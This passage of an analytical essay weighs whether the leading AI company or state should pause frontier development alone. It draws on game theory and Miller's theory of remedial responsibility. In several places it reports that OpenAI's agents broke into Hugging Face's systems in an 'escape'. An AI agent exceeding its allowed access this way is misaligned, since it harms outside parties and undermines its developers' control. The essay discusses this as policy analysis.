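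It is hard to say whether the leader held back first, because people disagreed about who the leader was. On 17 September, Karpf, judging Anthropic mainly as a business, wrote that it was "currently winning" and pointed to its two profitable quarters in a row and its success against OpenAI.

That same month, Axios reported that OpenAI's leaders were speaking openly about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The company had just released Astra and had a stronger, unreleased model that had produced a proof for one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. In November, Google said its newest Gemini model ranked first on an index of coding agents.

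Three companies had some claim to first place within about eleven weeks. The claims don't strictly conflict, since one company can make more money while another has the best unreleased model and a third leads in coding.

Holding a model back also makes a company look weaker than it is. When OpenAI delayed Astra in August, a ranking of released models would have shown only its older ones. The more a leader withholds, the harder it is for outsiders to see that it leads, unless they can access its unreleased models, as the embedded evaluators would.

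### Were the companies volunteering?

OpenAI couldn't have left its first pause to another company. If Google had stopped training in July, OpenAI would still have needed to secure its own computers. The same is true of OpenAI's September pause, and probably of Anthropic's in August.

Suppose another escape would cost OpenAI 10 in lawsuits, repairs and lost customers, while a pause that prevents it would cost 4. OpenAI would be better off pausing whatever its rivals do, even if it didn't care that the pause also makes other people safer.

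The pauses can still benefit others. Hugging Face was the victim in July, and a company that counted only its own losses would take too little care. OpenAI may have considered others' losses too. But because the pause could have served OpenAI's own interests, it is poor evidence that a leading company will sacrifice those interests for everyone's benefit.

Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence because no incident forced it, but the company still had reasons of its own. Protecting the weights stops rivals from stealing them, and a better-aligned model is a better product. A reputation for caution also attracts staff. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. If he is right, competitors may copy some kinds of restraint to attract staff, even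 without an agreement.

He also says that Anthropic has sometimes given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. But the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, and that in some cases it had little choice.

Almost everything we know about these pauses, including how long they lasted and what work continued, comes from the companies themselves. A company might describe an ordinary delay as caution because that sounds better than being late. Independent evaluators with full access could check these claims.

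Anthropic will face a harder test in January 2027. If its safeguards still fall short and a competitor is about to overtake it, the company would lose much more by waiting longer than it did in the first six weeks, and its written policy wouldn't require it to wait.

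## Is it fair and wise to ask the strongest to hold back?

If Anthropic kept waiting in January while a competitor overtook it, it would give up its lead for something that benefits everyone, and its rivals would give up nothing. We can't use game theory to judge whether that would be fair, because an equilibrium only describes what players might do.

People who say the strongest should act may be answering any of three questions: who can do the job with the least total burden, who ought to bear that burden, or what happens in the long run if the same actor always bears it.

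The strong player isn't always the one who can volunteer with the smallest burden. In the earlier example of the swimmer and the victim's parent, the parent is the strong player because of a larger stake, but the total burden is smaller if the swimmer goes in. Neither fact settles who ought to bear the burden.

### Capacity, cause and fault

In *Distributing responsibilities*, Miller (2001) considers who has to put a bad situation right when several people or states could. Miller's reason for choosing somebody, quoted by the philosopher Thom Brooks, is that letting suffering continue when we could relieve it is "morally intolerable".

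On the principle of capacity, the duty to help falls on whoever is best able to, such as the strongest swimmer on a beach. On the principle of causal contribution, it falls on whoever brought the situation about, even by accident. Moral responsibility also requires fault. A bystander who pushes someone into a lake is to blame for the emergency, but one who faints and knocks someone in has only caused it.

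Miller thinks capacity mixes up how effective a rescuer would be with how heavily the rescue would burden them. *The Capacity to Aid* (2019), a blog post that quotes the passage, describes his example of a swimmer who is slightly stronger than the others but afraid. It isn't obvious that this person should go in ahead of a calmer swimmer.

The blog post, by contrast, counts only ability and opportunity as capacity. It describes two equally able rescuers, one in work clothes and the other in a swimsuit, and concludes that they are equally obligated even though the rescue would ruin the work clothes. That may be right about their duty to make sure somebody saves the child. But if one rescuer is enough, sparing the clothes seems a good reason to choose the one in the swimsuit.

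Miller later expanded his list of principles. According to Dzah's thesis on Miller's 2007 book about global justice, the expanded list has six factors, including community ties and having benefited from the situation.

Brooks (2002), in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objects that Miller's theory could let off states that caused the suffering and were to blame for it. One answer is that the most urgent task is to end the suffering. Iwaki (2024), in *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent*, points out that Miller starts from a problem to be solved, whereas some other philosophers start from a debt. A drowning person can't wait for others to find out who pushed them in. A swimmer can rescue them now, and whoever pushed them can pay for the swimmer's ruined clothes later.

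### A legal example

The 1992 *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* combines several of these ideas. Under it, countries should protect the climate according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and developed countries "should take the lead". Developed countries have the capacity to act, and they also helped cause the problem. The preamble notes that they had produced the largest share of past and then-current emissions.

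These two reasons usually apply to the same countries because industry brought both wealth and emissions. In a thesis on sharing the burden of climate change, McLaughlin argues that the ability to pay can stand in for historical responsibility.

The convention also says that climate policies should achieve global benefits "at the lowest possible cost". This principle concerns where to make the cuts, which might be in a poor country with old power stations even if a rich country ought to pay. The principles the convention lists don't specify how much more the leading countries must do than the others.

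Miller (2008), in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, is wary of relying on past emissions, because most of the people responsible for the older ones are dead and their descendants would have to bear the burden. This is much less of a problem in AI, because most of the people who built today's models are alive and their companies still exist.

Iwaki's point that we can hardly measure each actor's share in causing a problem with many causes does apply to AI. Chipmakers, investors, researchers who published their methods and rivals who copied them have all helped to advance the technology. It is easier to work out what each of them could do now.

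### Who should hold back in AI?

Applied to the risks of AI development, the principles give different answers:

| Principle | Who should hold back or pay |
|---|---|
| Capacity, judged by effectiveness | The leader, if the aim is to slow the frontier |
| Capacity, judged by cost | Whoever would lose least, which may be a follower |
| Causal contribution | Everyone who has advanced the frontier, and probably the leader most |
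| Moral responsibility | Whoever has been most careless, whatever its position |
| Benefit | The companies and states that gain most from AI |

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the main principles for assigning responsibility all pointed to OpenAI. Its agents had done the damage, only it could secure its own computers, and anyone who thought its precautions inadequate could also blame it. But the principles conflict when a careful leader is just ahead of a careless follower, because only the leader can slow frontier development while the follower deserves more of the blame. The follower is also unlikely to accept the burden, and Brooks notes that no international mechanism holds blameworthy states to account.

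We can also ask only so much of a rescuer. Miller (2007), in *The Responsibility to Protect Human Rights*, argues that nobody has to face a danger as great as the victim's. He suggests comparing the risk with those we accept every day, such as crossing a road. Where rescue would demand more than anyone can fairly be asked to bear, he thinks the victims may have a right to protection and every possible rescuer may still be entitled to refuse.

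A leading AI company could say the same about losing first place. This is a fair defence if it is being asked to protect people from dangers that others created, but a much weaker one if the danger comes from its own models. A factory can't justify continuing to poison a river by saying that stopping is expensive. Much of the disagreement about what the leader owes is about whether its restraint is more like rescuing people or ceasing to endanger them.

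### Letting one player act and the others pay

The player who acts doesn't have to bear the cost. In the earlier group of three, each player gets a benefit of 10, and their costs of acting are 3, 4 and 5. If the strongest acts, that player ends up with 7 and the others with 10 each. If each of the others then pays the strongest 1, all three end up with 9.

This resembles the principle Miller prefers for climate change, which he calls equal sacrifice. He would exempt societies where poverty is endemic and have the rest give up the same amount of economic growth per person. In the example, each player gives up 1.

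A promise of payment can also make the strongest player more likely to act. If the others promise to pay the strongest a total of 2 for acting, that player's net cost falls from 3 to 1, and the ratio of cost to stake falls to 0.1. The fully mixed equilibrium then disappears, because in this group it exists only while the lowest ratio is above 0.2.

But the equilibria in which somebody else acts remain, because the strongest player gets 10 from free-riding and only 9 from acting. To be sure that the strongest acts, the others would have to promise more than 3. If they paid 1.6 each, the strongest would get 10.2 and the others 8.4, which is still much better for them than acting themselves.

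The two payers have a smaller free-riding problem of their own. If one pays the whole 2, it ends up with 8, while the other keeps 10.

### What could AI companies or states pay with?

For safety research, it would be enough for companies to put money or computing power into a common fund. The fund would support whichever of them could do the work most cheaply, as long as that company published the results.

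A pause is harder to compensate because the leader mainly gives up its position. Followers could compensate the leader by slowing down too. If the leader is four months ahead and everyone stops for three, it is still four months ahead. But this requires every player to stop, so one volunteer is no longer enough.

States have more to offer one another, such as access to chips or markets. Miller suggests that countries which keep to a climate agreement could make trade deals conditional on others keeping to it too. He also discusses countries that can't easily send troops on humanitarian missions, such as Switzerland, whose army exists only for national defence. He asks whether some of them could do more of the rebuilding afterwards. Similarly, a state with no leading AI company could help pay for the inspectors that a pause would need.

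The players would struggle to agree on a price, though. The strongest player in the example could claim that its cost was 3.9 instead of 3. If the players shared that cost equally, the others would pay 1.3 each, and the strongest would end up with 9.6 instead of 9. It couldn't claim more than 4, because the group would then turn to the next player. In a pause, the group has no such alternative, because only the leader can slow the frontier. Only other people's estimates of what first place is worth would keep the leader from exaggerating.

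Timing is another problem. If the followers pay first, the leader might take the money and continue in secret, and if the leader pauses first, the followers might refuse to pay. The deal also carries a legal risk. Felstead warned that a joint pause might count as an illegal agreement between competitors, and paying a rival to hold back would look even more like one.

Paying people to stop doing something dangerous can encourage others to start. If developers could earn money by not training risky models, more of them would announce plans to train some. Compensation therefore makes more sense for a company that does safety work for everyone than for one that only makes its own models safe.

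### Do the weak exploit the strong?

Suppose the same three players face ten emergencies, and the strongest always has the lowest cost. Without payments, the strongest ends up with 70 and the others with 100 each. Diekmann calls this the "strength of weakness", and Olson made a similar complaint about large members of groups.

Acting is in the strongest player's interest, since that player would do no better in the mixed equilibrium and would get nothing if nobody acted. This doesn't show that the arrangement is fair, because a person can be exploited while still gaining something. A better reply to the charge of unfairness is that the burden may rotate. In the Zurich experiments, people took turns at having the lowest cost. The leading American AI companies also change places often, so the burden might even out among them. If the United States always stayed ahead of China, though, the burden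 wouldn't even out between the two countries.

Miller worries about the same thing in humanitarian intervention, where any rule for choosing a rescuer would select some states more often than others. He adds that an unequal burden needn't be arbitrary if the state bearing it helped cause the crisis. By the same reasoning, a developer that pays to contain a danger from its own model isn't being exploited.

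### Players who try to look weak

When everybody expects the strongest player to act, that player can gain by looking weak. If the player with a cost of 3 convinces the others that its cost is 6, they will expect the player with a cost of 4 to act, and the pretender will get 10 instead of 7. But if the player with a cost of 4 also pretends, perhaps nobody will act.

A leading AI company could make itself look weaker by keeping its best model secret or underreporting its test results. It could also exaggerate what a pause would cost. Outside evaluators who can see unreleased models would make it harder to hide a lead, but they would struggle to check the company's claims about lost sales.

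An actor can also stay weak on purpose. As Miller says of military power, a state's capacity to help depends on its past policies. If the companies that are best at safety research always have to do it for everyone, other companies have less reason to become good at it.

The same incentive could usefully discourage companies from racing, because being first would be worth less if the leader were expected to hold back. Some might aim for a close second instead, but they would at least have a reason not to overtake the leader.

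### What if the next in line is less careful?

Anthropic raises the most serious objection to a lone pause, which is that stopping could put a less careful developer in the lead. On this view, the most careful company should be the last to stop, because it does the most good by staying ahead.

This argument applies only if the leader is actually more careful than its followers. If the leader is more reckless, its pause lets a more careful company take the lead. Companies are also poor judges of their own care, and if each believes it is the most careful, none will pause. The argument is also weak against a pause shorter than the leader's lead.

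Some people who want Anthropic to pause alone go further and argue that it doesn't matter which company leads. If a sufficiently capable AI can work out how to keep AI under control, they say, whichever company leads will use it for that, since no company wants to lose control of its own systems. If the problem is much harder than that, everyone will fail.

But this leaves out the cases in between, where a solution exists but takes time or money that a careless company wouldn't spend. Who is ahead matters most in those cases. And even a company that wants to keep control may take a bad risk because it is afraid of losing the race.

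### Does a pause protect the leader?

Critics suspect, by contrast, that a pause for everyone would benefit the company calling for it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) quotes the analyst Holger Mueller, who asked whether Anthropic wanted a freeze to catch up or just to protect its position. He thought a freeze would help the company stay ahead in selling AI to businesses. David Sacks, an informal adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would in effect ban cheaper open models.

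The critics are right that a general freeze can favour whoever is ahead, because the leader would keep the best product on the market while its followers were forbidden to improve theirs. It might then be fairer for the leader to compensate the followers. Stafford and Trager describe such a bargain, in which the leader shares discoveries with a follower that stays out of one area.

If a ceiling on capability were set at the leader's present level, the leader would have to stop at once, while the followers could carry on until they reached it. Some people propose a similar rule for climate change, under which each person has an equal right to emit greenhouse gases and countries below their limit may emit more. Miller doesn't think that rule can be the main basis for sharing the costs of climate change. In AI, the leader would lose its lead under a ceiling, so a leader that proposed one would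 be hard to accuse of protecting itself. But more companies would end up with models at the most dangerous permitted level.

A proposal isn't wrong just because it serves the interests of whoever makes it. Miller observes that governments tend to choose whichever principles of fairness suit them, but that having to argue from principle rules out their most selfish demands. For example, no country could seriously propose that it should do nothing while every other country does something.

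Mueller's suspicion hardly applies to a company that pauses alone, because it gives up part of its lead. Anthropic's six-week delay therefore counts somewhat in its favour, though the delay could still benefit the company if it helped bring about laws harder on its competitors. Another analyst, Rob Enderle, told SiliconANGLE that he saw the June proposal as marketing aimed at investors.

### Should Anthropic pause alone?

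After Anthropic argued in June that pausing alone would achieve little, people debated online whether it should pause anyway. Those in favour suggested that it stop developing more capable models for three months, put all its resources into safety, and let outsiders check that it was doing so. It would also announce that there was a serious risk of losing control of AI and ask the other companies to join.

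They believe that a lone pause would be expensive enough to convince governments and rivals that the danger was real. Their case rests on this, not on the few months of delay that the pause could bring. As evidence, they cite Anthropic's decision earlier in the year to hold back the general release of Mythos Preview, which they think got more attention from governments than the model's hacking abilities would have got alone. They also expect that OpenAI and Google DeepMind would face great pressure to follow, since the heads of both have talked about stopping if others did.

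Opponents answered that Anthropic could do this only once, couldn't undo the damage to its position, and was very unlikely to start a worldwide pause. Some also thought that stopping all work on better models would hurt its revenue far more than its dispute with the Pentagon had.

The leader has most reason to pause when it thinks others will follow, whereas players in a volunteer's dilemma should act when they think nobody else will. Suppose a three-month pause would lower Anthropic's payoff by 10 and a joint pause would raise it by 50. If the lone pause had no other benefit, it would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a joint pause by more than 20 percentage points. The two sides disagree mainly about how much it would raise that chance, and neither has much evidence.

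A smaller step is a way to find out while giving up less. If it meant giving up only 2, it would need to raise the chance by just over 4 points. It would also be less convincing, because people could dismiss it as an ordinary delay. Anthropic's six weeks are a step of this kind.

### Should the United States go first?

Some advocates of a worldwide halt argue that the United States should stop first, out of self-interest, because it is ahead. A far more capable AI might let the United States disable China's nuclear weapons. If the Chinese government saw this coming, it might attack before it lost the ability to retaliate. As the likely target, the United States has a great deal to gain from stopping. If the United States could prove that it had stopped, China would have less reason to hurry. China couldn't remove its fear by stopping its own programme, because the fear comes from the American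 one.

On this argument, the leader has a large stake because it leads. The argument holds even if war is unlikely, since it is very important to avoid even a small chance of a nuclear attack. But China would still be ambitious after a halt had removed its fear. If it continued for more than seven months and moved ahead, the United States would then have the same reason to be afraid.

Advocates could reply that China would see this too, and would stop before it became the target. But relying on each country's fear that the other might attack is a dangerous way to keep an agreement. Some advocates accept that a worldwide halt would probably need the threat of nuclear force behind it. Each country would also need proof that the other had stopped.

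The United States could begin by stopping all its companies for two months, rather than indefinitely, and inviting China to join on condition that each side could inspect the other. If China refused, the United States would still be about five months ahead. No single American company has that large a lead.
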